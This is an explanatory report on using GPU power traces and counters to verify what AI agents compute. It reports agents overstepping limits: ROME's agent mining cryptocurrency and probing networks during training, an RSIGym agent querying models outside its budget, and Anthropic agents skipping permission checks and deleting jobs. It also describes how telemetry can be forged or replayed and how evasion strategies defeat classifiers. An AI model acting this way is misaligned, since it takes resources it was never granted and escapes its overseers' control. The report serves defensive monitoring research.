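# Can workload classification verify what computation an AI agent is running?

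## What it means to verify a computation

Workload classification means inferring what kind of work an AI chip is doing from signals it gives off, such as its power draw, without reading the code or data. A workload is the computation that a chip, or a cluster of linked chips, runs over some period. Researchers mostly distinguish three types: training, which changes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs); inference, which runs a model with fixed weights to produce outputs; and non-AI work, such as cryptocurrency mining or scientific simulation.

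The idea of verifying a computation comes largely from AI governance. Under several proposals, governments would register, inspect or forbid large training runs, so inspectors would need a way to tell whether a data centre is training a model. A second use has since emerged inside AI companies, which want to detect unauthorized use of compute by AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It can write code and start jobs on a cluster, and some agents have used compute that nobody had granted them.

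*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about AI systems. In this report, the claim is that a cluster ran only authorized work. The verifier is whoever checks that claim, such as a lab's security team, a cloud provider or an outside inspector. The operator is whoever controls the hardware and its software.

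### Training and inference on a GPU

Most AI work runs on GPUs, chips with many small arithmetic units and fast memory beside them. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists three limits on any computation on such a chip: the speed of the arithmetic, the speed at which data moves to and from memory, and the size of the memory. These limits affect training and inference differently, and classification depends on that difference.

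Training is a series of steps, each with three phases, which Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* explains for beginners. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model, layer by layer, to get its outputs. In the backward pass, it works back from the error in those outputs to compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error. In the optimizer update, it uses the gradients to change the weights.

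The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it needs two matrix products per layer instead of one. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by its weights $W$ to get $Y = XW$. In the backward pass, the chip starts from $G$, the gradient of the error with respect to $Y$, and computes two products that each take as much computation as $XW$: $X^{T}G$, the gradient for the weights, and $GW^{T}$, the gradient for the previous layer. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per weight per token, while inference takes two because it uses only the forward pass.

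The optimizer update differs from the rest of the training step. For every weight, the chip fetches the weight, its gradient and, with the widely used Adam optimizer, two running averages, does a little arithmetic and writes the results back. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current that a GPU draws. They expect memory bandwidth to limit the optimizer update, which makes it quieter than the rest of the step. In their recordings, this phase distinguishes training more than any other feature does. The phase shrinks, though, under LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which updates only a small set of added parameters.

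Inference has two phases, prefill and decode, and involves no backward pass or optimizer update. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the weights and the cache again for each new token.

How heavily a phase loads the arithmetic units depends on its arithmetic intensity, $I$, the number of operations per byte moved. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses the standard "roofline" formula: a chip with peak arithmetic speed $P$ and memory bandwidth $B$ can reach at most $\min(P, B \cdot I)$ operations per second. Work is memory-bound below the critical intensity $P/B$, because the arithmetic units wait for data, and compute-bound above it.

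For the main matrix multiplications, the intensity in operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens that share one reading of the weights, because a weight usually takes two bytes and each token needs two operations with it. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates a critical value of 240 for Google's TPU v5e chip. A training batch holds far more than 240 tokens, and so does a typical prompt. In decode, each request supplies only one token per step, so the chip would have to serve 240 requests at once to reach that value. Even then, looking up earlier tokens in the cache would stay memory-bound, because each request has its own cache. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, estimates that the Qwen3 family of models moves roughly 100 times more bytes per operation in decode than in prefill.

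Training also uses more memory than inference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, How To Scale Your Model estimates that inference takes 26 GB for weights, plus 6.7 GB of cache for a request of 8,192 tokens. Training the same model might take 40 GB for weights, 100 GB for the optimizer's running averages and about 2.5 TB for intermediate results that the backward pass needs, which have to be split across many chips.

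A verifier cannot identify training from a single reading, because training and inference both have phases that keep the arithmetic units busy (the forward and backward passes in training, prefill in inference) and phases that are memory-bound (the optimizer update in training, decode in inference). They differ in the order and rhythm of these phases. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power every tenth of a second over 1,788 fine-tuning runs (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model) and 405 inference runs. Fine-tuning shows nested cycles, with a short burst of high power in each forward pass, a longer and more variable stretch in each backward pass, then the update, and a deep drop whenever the program pauses to save a copy of the model. During inference, power swings between prefill and decode without the deep drops. Inference can also be periodic,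 since requests that start together tend to finish together, so a regular beat in the power is not enough to identify training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that training takes three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens, and that no disguise can remove this gap without giving up the training. The argument holds for full training, but a power meter measures energy, not tokens, so the gap helps only a verifier who knows how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that trains on few tokens in an hour may use no more energy than one that serves many. The gap is also smaller under LoRA, because the chip can skip the product $X^{T}G$ for all the weights that stay fixed.

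### Five questions about a job

Someone who asks what a chip was running may want to know any of five things:

- What type of work ran?
- How much of it ran?
- Which program ran, and with which model?
- Who started it?
- Did that party have permission?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) separate the first four in much the same way in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposes that cloud providers check customers' work on behalf of regulators. They thought providers could probably determine the type and amount of computation in very large jobs from data they mostly collect already, such as billing records, power use and network traffic. Billing records are especially useful for checking the amount because customers can hardly falsify them, and the hardware a customer rented multiplied by the hours sets an upper limit on what the customer ran. They considered it feasible to check identity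 for the few customers who rent at that scale, although names, addresses and network locations can all be forged. In their view, providers could not verify the program and its data without looking at the customer's code, which cloud services deliberately prevent.

A verifier can study the same power trace for two separate purposes, using its rhythm to learn the type of computation or its total energy to learn the amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) consider only the amount. They point out that very different amounts of computation can produce an identical trace, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage.

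Unlike the other four questions, which concern the job itself, the question of permission concerns a decision somebody made about the job. That person usually made the decision beforehand and somewhere else, and it leaves no trace on the chip.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company gets approval on Monday to fine-tune a model on customer-service transcripts, and runs the job on one GPU for three hours. On Tuesday night, an AI agent that has the researcher's credentials for other purposes finds the script and runs it again on the same GPU. The code, model, data and chip are identical, and the power traces are nearly so. A perfect classifier would correctly label both jobs "training". A perfect reading of the program would not distinguish them either, and the job log might show the researcher's account for both. The jobs differ in the company's record of approvals, which has an entry for Monday's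 run but none for Tuesday's.

Classification can still help determine whether a computation is permitted when the rule refers to types of computation. If a company reserves a cluster for inference, a classifier that detects training there has found a violation. The same goes for a treaty that allows inference and restricts training. On a research cluster where staff routinely train models, the label "training" doesn't show whether a particular run was approved. Similarly, if an agent runs unapproved inference on a cluster where inference is normal, the label "inference" doesn't reveal the violation.

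### Four families of method

To classify work by type, the verifier records chips doing training, inference and other work, and labels each recording with its type. It then uses these examples to fit a statistical model that assigns new recordings to one of the types. The recordings may be telemetry (a chip's reports about itself, such as its power, temperature and memory use) or measurements from an instrument outside the chip. The verifier must trust that the recordings are genuine and that the examples resemble what the monitored chips will do. The second condition is hard to meet when somebody uses an evasion strategy (a way of making one type of work look like another), because the examples cover only the strategies that the verifier thought of.

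In the signature check, the operator declares which workloads will run, and the verifier records their signals and then flags any later signal unlike the recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, argues that this check is harder to evade than classification because hidden work has to resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training. It also needs no examples of prohibited work. However, its reliability depends on the recordings. If they leave out a declared workload, the check flags permitted work, and if someone ran training while the verifier was recording, the check may accept training later.

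The signature check comes closest to testing whether a job was permitted, provided that the declaration matches what the company approved. It would still pass the agent's Tuesday night job if that kind of fine-tuning were on the list. It could catch a chip that was running work while declared idle.

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its own identity and the software loaded on it, and the verifier compares the statement with a list of acceptable software. The verifier must trust the chip's maker, the secrecy of the key and the low-level code that examines the software before the chip signs. Attestation shows which program ran only as far as the loaded software determines it, because a machine can load exactly the approved software and then use it to run an unapproved job. Attestation could also protect the other methods by guaranteeing that telemetry comes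 from a real chip, but Kimpson and colleagues write that the attested monitoring code for this does not yet exist.

In recomputation, the verifier takes a job's recorded inputs, runs the computation again on trusted hardware and compares the result with the reported one. Agreement is good evidence that the declared work produced that result, but the verifier has to trust the record and know how closely two honest runs agree. Recomputation cannot detect anything missing from the record, so a chip may do all its declared work and also run something undeclared. Kimpson and colleagues therefore treat recomputation as a separate problem from their own. They assume that the declared work ran, and ask how much else could have run beside it without showing on the power meter.

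### Three positions an adversary may hold

How far any of these methods can be trusted depends on how much access the adversary has. A user has an account and can run programs. An administrator controls the operating system, the drivers and the monitoring software. The owner of the hardware can do all of that and can also open the case, move the chips or detach a sensor.

Telemetry is fairly trustworthy when the person who might try to falsify it is a user. Rahman and Tajdari describe a cloud tenant who controls the programs on a rented GPU but not the operating system or the hardware. Such a tenant can change the readings only by changing the work, which generally slows it down.

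An administrator has an easier way, because they control the software that reads the chip's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp note that this software could return invented numbers, or replay the readings of an authorized job while another one runs. They add that improving the classifier would not help, since its input would be forged. For this reason, they and Kimpson favour a probe on the power supply. Kimpson assumes an operator who controls all the software on the GPU but cannot reach the probe. In the terms used here, that operator is an administrator, even if they also own the chip.

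The owner can tamper with the probe unless the verifier guards it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site. Rahman and Tajdari use only telemetry and instead call for tamper-resistant hardware, with counters that the owner cannot alter, readings signed with a key inside the chip, and a monitoring program that the owner cannot replace with a less strict one.

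An AI agent normally starts as a user, with its own account or a borrowed one, and can start any job that account is allowed to start. If it obtains an administrator's credentials, it gains an administrator's powers, and telemetry is no longer good evidence. It cannot unclip a probe through software, so it would need a person's help to gain the owner's powers.

In much of the research on classification, the adversary is a company or state that owns its chips and wants to hide training from an inspector. A lab watching its own agents has an advantage over that inspector because it owns the hardware and can install any sensor it likes. But the lab's task is harder, because it has to pick out an unapproved job among approved jobs of the same type, while the inspector often has to enforce a rule about types of work.

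### Measuring errors

A detector usually scores short stretches of signal, called windows, and flags each window whose score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of unpermitted windows that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted windows that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all windows that it classifies correctly.

Papers tend to report accuracy first, but it can mislead badly when violations are rare. A day of activity on one GPU can be divided into 17,280 five-second windows. If an agent trains a model without permission for 20 minutes, 240 of those windows are violations. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 228 of them, along with 852 of the 17,040 permitted windows. Nearly four in five of its flags are false, yet its accuracy is 95%. A detector that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 98.6%,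 because it would be correct on every permitted window.

The mix of work in a test set therefore matters a good deal. Of the 1,404 runs that Rahman and Tajdari collected, 867 were training, which may be very different from the mix on a cluster used mostly to serve models. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences when a provider wrongly reports a customer to a regulator.

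Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed detections. An inspector looking for secret training may accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that has to answer to customers. Kimpson aims for a false-positive rate of 5% by fixing the threshold in advance at the score that 95% of windows fall below in a separate recording of declared work. A monitor that runs all day doesn't have to raise an alarm at every flagged window. Kimpson's raises one only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged. Kimpson also measures false alarms per hour and the share of time spent in alarm, which are closer to what a security team would experience.

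Results also depend on what counts as a violation. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, calls a window "training" only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, and excludes windows with only part of a step from the detection rate. This is reasonable, but the resulting rate covers only windows that contain the most recognizable part of training.

A detector can do very well on recordings similar to those used to build it and fail on anything else. Researchers therefore use held-out tests, which measure the detector on a strategy, model or chip that played no part in building it. Passing one of these tests implies little about the others. Gargiulo and Kulp hold out each AI model in turn and, separately, each evasion strategy, and their detector does worse on unfamiliar strategies than on unfamiliar models. Rahman and Tajdari also hold out whole types of GPU.

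For a verifier who faces an adversary, the test on a held-out strategy is the most informative of these, but it probably still overstates how well the detector would perform. The same researchers devised the held-out strategy and the others, and an adversary may devise one that resembles none of them.

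## Agents that used compute without permission

Two research teams have each described an AI agent that used compute without permission. One agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that its developers had set aside for training, and the other sent a few requests to language models outside its budget. Neither team reports using a workload classifier. A classifier might have helped detect the mining, which is a different type of work from anything the agent was supposed to do, but it would not have helped with the requests, because they were ordinary inference.

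### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

An Alibaba-affiliated team built ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other multi-step tasks, and described its training in *Let It Flow* (2025). The training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the model's weights change to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME had to run commands and code during its attempts, so each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the network and other machines.

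Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which means repeating a simple calculation an enormous number of times to earn digital currency. The team first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

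The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and the records of the reinforcement learning runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team saw the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic. The agent had not been asked to do this in any of its tasks, and none of them required it. The agent had also opened a remote-access connection from a cloud machine to an outside address. It had used the project's GPUs for mining, which took compute away from training and raised costs.

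The logs are better evidence than the timing, because an intruder's program might also have been active whenever the sandboxes were busy, but it would not normally appear in the logs as the model's own tool calls. However, the team does not reproduce the logs in its account of the incident or explain how the traffic got out of the sandbox. It also does not say how many GPU hours were lost or how long the mining went on before the first alert. Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, reported that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to requests for comment. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, since no prompt called for it, but does not show how mining would have earned the agent a better score.

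The firewall reacted to network traffic, not to the computation. Mining tends to leave traces on a network because miners normally receive work from outside computers and send back results. An unapproved job that kept its data and results inside the cluster might not have triggered any alert.

A classifier on the training servers could have covered that gap if it could reliably tell mining from training. It might also have estimated how much compute the agent had diverted. The team would still have needed its tool-call logs to identify the culprit, because the classifier would give an intruder's mining the same label as an agent's.

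Afterwards, the team built training tasks with similar opportunities for unsafe behaviour, along with examples of an agent completing them safely. The team also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios.

### Inference inside a training run

To recognize mining on those servers, a classifier would have needed a baseline of their normal work, which in reinforcement learning is a mixture of inference and training.

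The ROME team divides the process into three stages. In the rollout stage, the model writes an action, the environment returns a result, and this repeats for many turns until the attempt ends. This stage is inference because the weights stay fixed. In the reward stage, software scores each attempt. In the training stage, the GPUs run forward and backward passes on the recorded attempts and update the weights. The updated weights go back to the GPUs that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again.

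Other kinds of training don't need rollouts because their examples exist beforehand, so the chips can run one update after another. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own attempts, which go out of date as its weights change. An attempt by a much older version may contain mistakes that the current version no longer makes and lack mistakes that it now makes. ROME's training software therefore discards attempts that are more than a set number of versions old, so generation has to continue for as long as training does.

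Generation also tends to be the larger part of reinforcement learning. The ROME team cites earlier work in which rollouts accounted for roughly 70% of the cost. When the model being trained is an agent, one rollout stage can last hundreds of seconds, partly because the agent has to wait for its tools. Most attempts finish quickly, but a few run to the maximum length, and many GPUs are mostly idle until those finish.

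What a classifier would report depends on how the operator divides the GPUs between rollouts and weight updates. ROME's software can put the two stages on separate GPUs. A classifier that monitored only a rollout GPU would then report "inference" for the whole run, which would be correct for that chip even though it was helping to train a model. The software can also share GPUs between the stages. All of them generate rollouts at first, some switch to training once enough rollouts have accumulated, and then they switch back. On a GPU that switches, a classifier would report long stretches of inference interrupted by short bursts of training.

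An inspector enforcing a ban on training would therefore have to examine the whole cluster, or at least catch the bursts. But in a lab that permits reinforcement learning, "training" and "inference" are both normal labels for the same GPU, so neither is a reason to investigate.

### Fifteen requests outside a budget

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du et al., October 2026) presents an environment for testing how well AI agents can improve other models. The agent under test, called the research agent, works in a container without a GPU. To train a model, query one or run an evaluation, the agent calls a service over the network, and outside providers do the computing.

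Each run has a digital key with its own permissions and budget, which was $500 in most experiments. Before a service carries out a request, it checks with a central authorization service that the key permits the request and that there is money left in the budget. Afterward, it reports the cost, which is recorded in an itemized ledger. Once an agent has spent its budget, it cannot start anything else that costs money, and any training in progress stops. The services also keep their own records of what they ran, so the researchers do not have to rely on the agent's reports.

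In one run, a research agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a way to query models outside this system. It made 15 successful requests, which used about 102,000 tokens and would have cost $0.06 at list prices. The amount was trivial, but the agent broke two rules by making requests that did not count against its budget and by sending them to about 14 models when the experiment allowed only Opus 5 as a source of training data.

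The budget system had no record of any of this, because it charges only for requests that pass through its services. The agent's balance therefore stayed the same. A second AI agent, which monitors every run as it happens, noticed the activity. It reads the research agent's actions along with its training jobs, evaluations and spending, and reports anything unusual to the researchers. They stopped the run before the research agent had submitted a result, and excluded the run from the study.

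It is hard to judge from one catch how reliable such a monitor is. Meng and colleagues report results from 41 other runs, but they do not measure how often the monitor raises false alarms or misses violations. If it had missed a violation by another agent, the researchers might not know. Every submission passed a separate audit after its run, but those audits mainly checked for contaminated training data and invalid models.

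No measurement on the researchers' hardware could have revealed the requests, because the agent's container had no GPU and the models ran on the providers' chips. The providers would have had little chance of detecting them either. If the models used 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, 102,000 tokens would take about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations. A chip running at a full speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second would finish that in 20 seconds. Real inference is slower, but the requests would still have been a tiny part of a large stream of similar ones.

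### A campaign in which agents had permission to train

The *Athanor* campaign, also published in October 2026, used far more compute, but the agents had permission to use it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 a server with eight GPUs. Zhou and several of the others work at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The agents' goal was to improve a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as much as they could. In 104 hours, without any research advice from people, they raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. The version that the model's developer had trained to follow instructions scored 66.5.

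The GPUs were available for 3,315 hours in total. Training jobs took 54% of that time, sampling 17% and evaluation 22%. In the remaining 7%, no job was holding a GPU. Sampling here means generating answers, almost all of which the agents used for further training. Sampling and evaluation, which both consist mainly of inference, together took 39% of the GPU time even though the campaign's only purpose was training.

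The real share of inference was probably even higher. Most of the training time went to a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how their scores compare. GRPO took 40% of all available hours, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how those hours divide between writing answers, which is inference, and updating weights. If writing answers took 70% of them, as in the work that the ROME team cites, about two-thirds of all available hours went to inference and about a quarter to ordinary training steps.

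A monitor for this cluster would also have had to accept uneven signals as normal. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but utilization readings suggest that the GPUs were computing for only about 75%. During GRPO, chips often waited for the longest answer in a batch, which left them nearly idle for 155 GPU hours. Job lengths varied too. A typical GRPO job lasted 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes, while each agent's first full fine-tuning job took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours.

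Athanor also makes it harder to check whether a job was approved, because there is no list of approved jobs to compare with the GPUs' activity. In the example of the researcher's Monday and Tuesday jobs, somebody had approved one particular run, so a verifier could look for the matching entry. In Athanor, an operator sets the goal, the rules and the time limit beforehand, and the agents decide which jobs to run. Permission therefore covers any job that serves the goal and follows the rules. Earlier versions required approval for every experiment, but Zhou and colleagues found that this held stronger agents back more than it helped them.

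However, the system keeps a complete list of requested jobs. The agents work in sandboxes and have to request GPU time from a service outside them, which queues the requests, assigns GPUs, starts and stops the jobs, and tracks the time. The service records each request in a journal before starting anything. For every model that a job produces, the system also records the data, earlier models and code version used to make it. Over the campaign, the agents submitted 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations.

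With such a journal, an investigator can trace a job to the agent that requested it and read what the job was meant to do. The investigator must still judge whether the job was within the rules, but would have evidence to work from. The journal would also let a verifier use GPU signals to look for chips that are busy when no job is on record, without needing to know the type of work.

### Misuse that resembles permitted work

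Cryptocurrency mining is the easiest kind of misuse to catch by classifying workloads. An AI company has no reason to mine on a training cluster, so a reliable label of "mining" is enough to start an investigation, regardless of who started the job or what the company has approved.

Classifying workloads by type would reveal unapproved inference only on a cluster that never runs inference. Few training clusters are like this, because training now involves so much generation and evaluation. The amount of inference may be more informative than the workload type. If an agent served a large model for days, somebody could notice the missing GPU hours, but nobody would notice the equivalent of 15 requests.

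Neither incident involved an unapproved training run, but Athanor gives an idea of what one might look like. If one of the four agents had trained a model for its own purposes, it would have used the same software and GPUs as for its permitted work. A GRPO job of typical length on all eight GPUs of a server takes about 13 GPU hours, or 0.4% of the time available in the campaign. A classifier would have labelled the unapproved run "training", like the jobs before and after it. Telling them apart would have required examining the run's data and code, and perhaps what the agent wrote about it.

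This matters because safety researchers have bigger worries than mining. METR, an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that these agents had both the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without anyone knowing. Because running agents is inference, a rogue deployment on a company's own chips would mostly resemble the company's permitted use of its models.

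Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied a related problem in November 2026. They wanted to know whether a company can find AI agents that employees run on office computers without approval, and they set out in general terms why behaviour alone is not enough. They describe what an observer can see of a program $p$ as a pair:

$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p))$$

For a program $p$, $\beta(p)$ is its behaviour, such as the commands it runs and the timing of its connections, and $\iota(p)$ is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it connects to. Two programs $a$ and $b$ are "behavioural twins" if $\beta(a) = \beta(b)$ but $\iota(a) \neq \iota(b)$. A detector $f$ that uses only behaviour must give both the same result, $f(a) = f(b)$. If $a$ is an agent and $b$ is not, the detector either misses $a$ or wrongly flags $b$.

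Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows laptop with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as three of the agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI, such as a catalogue of software packages. One behavioural rule flagged any script-running program that had a secure web connection open while running system commands. The other applied the same test to all programs. The first rule detected 9 of the 12 agents and the second detected 10, but both also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads: the three with matching scripts and an ordinary software installation.

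Canale and Soulis's own program, Agent Detector, combines behaviour with identity by checking whether a program is connected to a known AI service. With ordinary user rights, it flagged none of the harmless workloads and found all 12 agents in most of its five runs. As they acknowledge, this result overstates how well the program works, because they had corrected it twice after seeing its mistakes on the same tests and they scanned for agents within seconds of starting them. They found an agent that connected only now and then in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. Agent Detector also misses agents that use an AI service it cannot identify.

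The argument also applies to GPUs if $\beta$ stands for the power trace. The researcher's Monday and Tuesday jobs are then effectively twins. In one respect the problem is harder on a GPU cluster. Canale and Soulis could tell an agent from its twin by the name of the service it contacted, but the researcher's two jobs also have the same identity.

The argument is weaker when the two jobs are not identical. Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules, and they accept that a detector with more information about timing and volume might distinguish agents from other automated programs. An agent that trained a larger model than any its company had declared might also produce an unfamiliar power trace, which a signature check could flag. How often unapproved work would stand out in this way depends on how varied the approved work is, and on a cluster like Athanor's it is very varied.

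### What AI companies publish about their own compute

To tell whether a job had permission, a company needs to know who started it, under which budget and for what purpose. Athanor and RSIGym keep such records, but they are research systems built for experiments with a handful of agents. Companies have published less about the clusters their staff and agents use every day.

Anthropic has described its internal monitoring in some detail, but most of the description covers what agents write and do rather than what the GPUs compute. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) treated a "persistent rogue internal deployment" as one way its models could cause serious harm. It listed automatic monitoring of how employees use Claude Code, its programming agent, among its safeguards. This monitoring is "offline", meaning it examines activity afterwards and does not block it. Anthropic's February 2026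 risk report listed the same safeguard, along with security monitoring and monitoring of proposed code changes.

According to a security blog's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)), AI models read samples of the company's internal traffic to look for suspicious behaviour. One monitor read everything that models wrote in the most common agent programs while using extended reasoning. Another, which also saw the prompts, read 25% of the tool calls with significant effects in common programming agents, 0.2% of other internal requests that involved tools, and 0.02% or less of the rest. A further stage filtered out false alarms and passed about 50 cases a week to human reviewers.

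The sampling rate greatly affects the chance of catching a small violation. If a monitor picks requests independently and at random at a rate $r$, the chance that it reads at least one of $n$ requests is $1 - (1 - r)^n$. For the 15 requests in the RSIGym incident, this is about 99% at a rate of 25% but only 3% at a rate of 0.2%. The monitor would still have to recognize that something was wrong with the request it read.

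The same report describes an incident that the monitoring missed. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. Nobody discovered these agents until one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. GPU signals would have shown, at most, that some chips had gone idle. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

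In *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), eSecurity Planet reported on 2 September that Anthropic was overhauling its security after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It is also building controls on its internal inference so that employees cannot accidentally run agents with weaker safeguards. These controls would apply directly to unapproved inference, because they act when an agent requests a model, before any chip starts working.

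Anthropic's published security measures also require staff with special privileges on its cloud systems to prove their identity again every hour. Two people must approve access to model weights, and a central system monitors for unusual activity. The company presents these measures mainly as protection against the theft of weights, but some of them would also limit what an agent could do with borrowed credentials.

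Outsiders cannot tell how well this works. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses of its monitoring from the public version of the August report. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten security measures it listed, without identifying which six. The summary of the report on ai.rud.is does not mention anyone comparing the hours GPUs were in use against approved jobs. METR relied partly on nonpublic information about how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use their models internally to assess the companies, so other researchers cannot repeat the assessment from published records.

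## Classifying work from the GPU's own counters

Nvidia's GPUs constantly measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use, and a company can read these counters without extra equipment. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings are enough to recognize training, even when someone has tried to disguise it. Other researchers had already used counters to find cryptocurrency miners, identify neural networks and check a model's size.

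### Earlier uses of counters

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) used hardware performance counters (HPC) to detect cryptocurrency mining on two laptops. These counters record events inside a processor, such as failed attempts to find data in its fast cache memory. The team recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second while running miners for 11 cryptocurrencies and, separately, 11 ordinary tasks, including video calls, 3D rendering and a molecular simulation. Their classifier distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, and five seconds of recording were enough.

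Mining is easy to detect because a miner repeats the same calculation, which produces a steady pattern of events. The pattern depends more on the cryptocurrency's algorithm than on the particular program, so accuracy stayed above 99% on Bitcoin miners that the classifier had not seen before. That accuracy did not carry over to a different processor model, so a verifier would have to make new recordings for each model. The team tested only mining on ordinary processors (CPUs), whereas ROME's agent mined on GPUs. They expected the method to work on GPUs too, but left that for future work.

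Gangwal and colleagues did not test any disguises. They argued that changing the pattern would slow the mining and reduce its profit, and they assumed that an attacker would not accept the loss.

Counters can also help identify which program is running. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published recordings of 3,430 training jobs on a cluster at MIT, each labelled with one of 26 neural network designs. The recordings include seven GPU readings, of which one is power, two are temperatures, two measure memory and two measure utilization (how busy the chip and its memory are). The best classifier identified the design correctly 93% of the time from one minute of these readings. It used only 28 numbers per recording, which measured how much each reading varied and how closely each pair of readings varied together.

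That result came from the middle of each job. In the first minute, no method scored much above 83%, possibly because loading and preparing data looks similar for every design. Nobody tried to disguise these jobs, and the experiment was meant to help operators match jobs to suitable hardware. Every job was training, so the experiment didn't test whether the readings can distinguish training from inference. But it suggests that a signature check on the same readings could sometimes detect when an operator declares one network and trains another.

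More detailed counters can provide evidence of a model's size. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks claims that a model running inference has at least, or at most, a certain size. A cloud customer could use this to find out whether a provider has quietly substituted a smaller model. Wave uses Nsight Compute, an Nvidia debugging tool, to read counters for each kernel, a small program that the GPU runs as a unit. The published code (sept-usc's *Wave*) then searches for a model that would fit the readings but violate the claim, and rejects the claim if it finds one.

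Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's accuracy at 87–93% and its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. That is far too slow for continuous monitoring, though a verifier might accept it for an occasional spot check. Wave's accuracy can't be compared with a training detector's, because Wave does not try to distinguish training from inference.

### Nine readings, once a second

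Rahman and Tajdari wanted counters that a verifier could read all the time without slowing anything down. They chose nine, which they read once a second through Nvidia's standard management software, NVML:

- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the rates at which the GPU sends data to the rest of the computer and receives data from it

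These readings contain none of the model's weights, data or code, so a cloud provider could collect them without inspecting what its customers are doing. This would avoid the obstacle Heim and colleagues described.

The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers disguised the training in 421 of them. Another 352 were inference runs, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included mining, scientific simulation, rendering and idle GPUs. Recording all the runs took about 65 hours, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. Real training jobs often last for hours or weeks, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the start of a job may not be typical of the rest.

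On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. During undisguised work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt that the GPU reported, which is good evidence that a counter is accurate if it hasn't been tampered with. In some of the disguised runs, the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI work and simulations. Monitoring only the GPU would have missed this side effect.

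To classify a recording, their software first cuts it into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 numbers, called features, for each window. Most are simple statistics for one counter, such as its average, its highest value and how much it varies. Others describe timing or the relationship between two counters.

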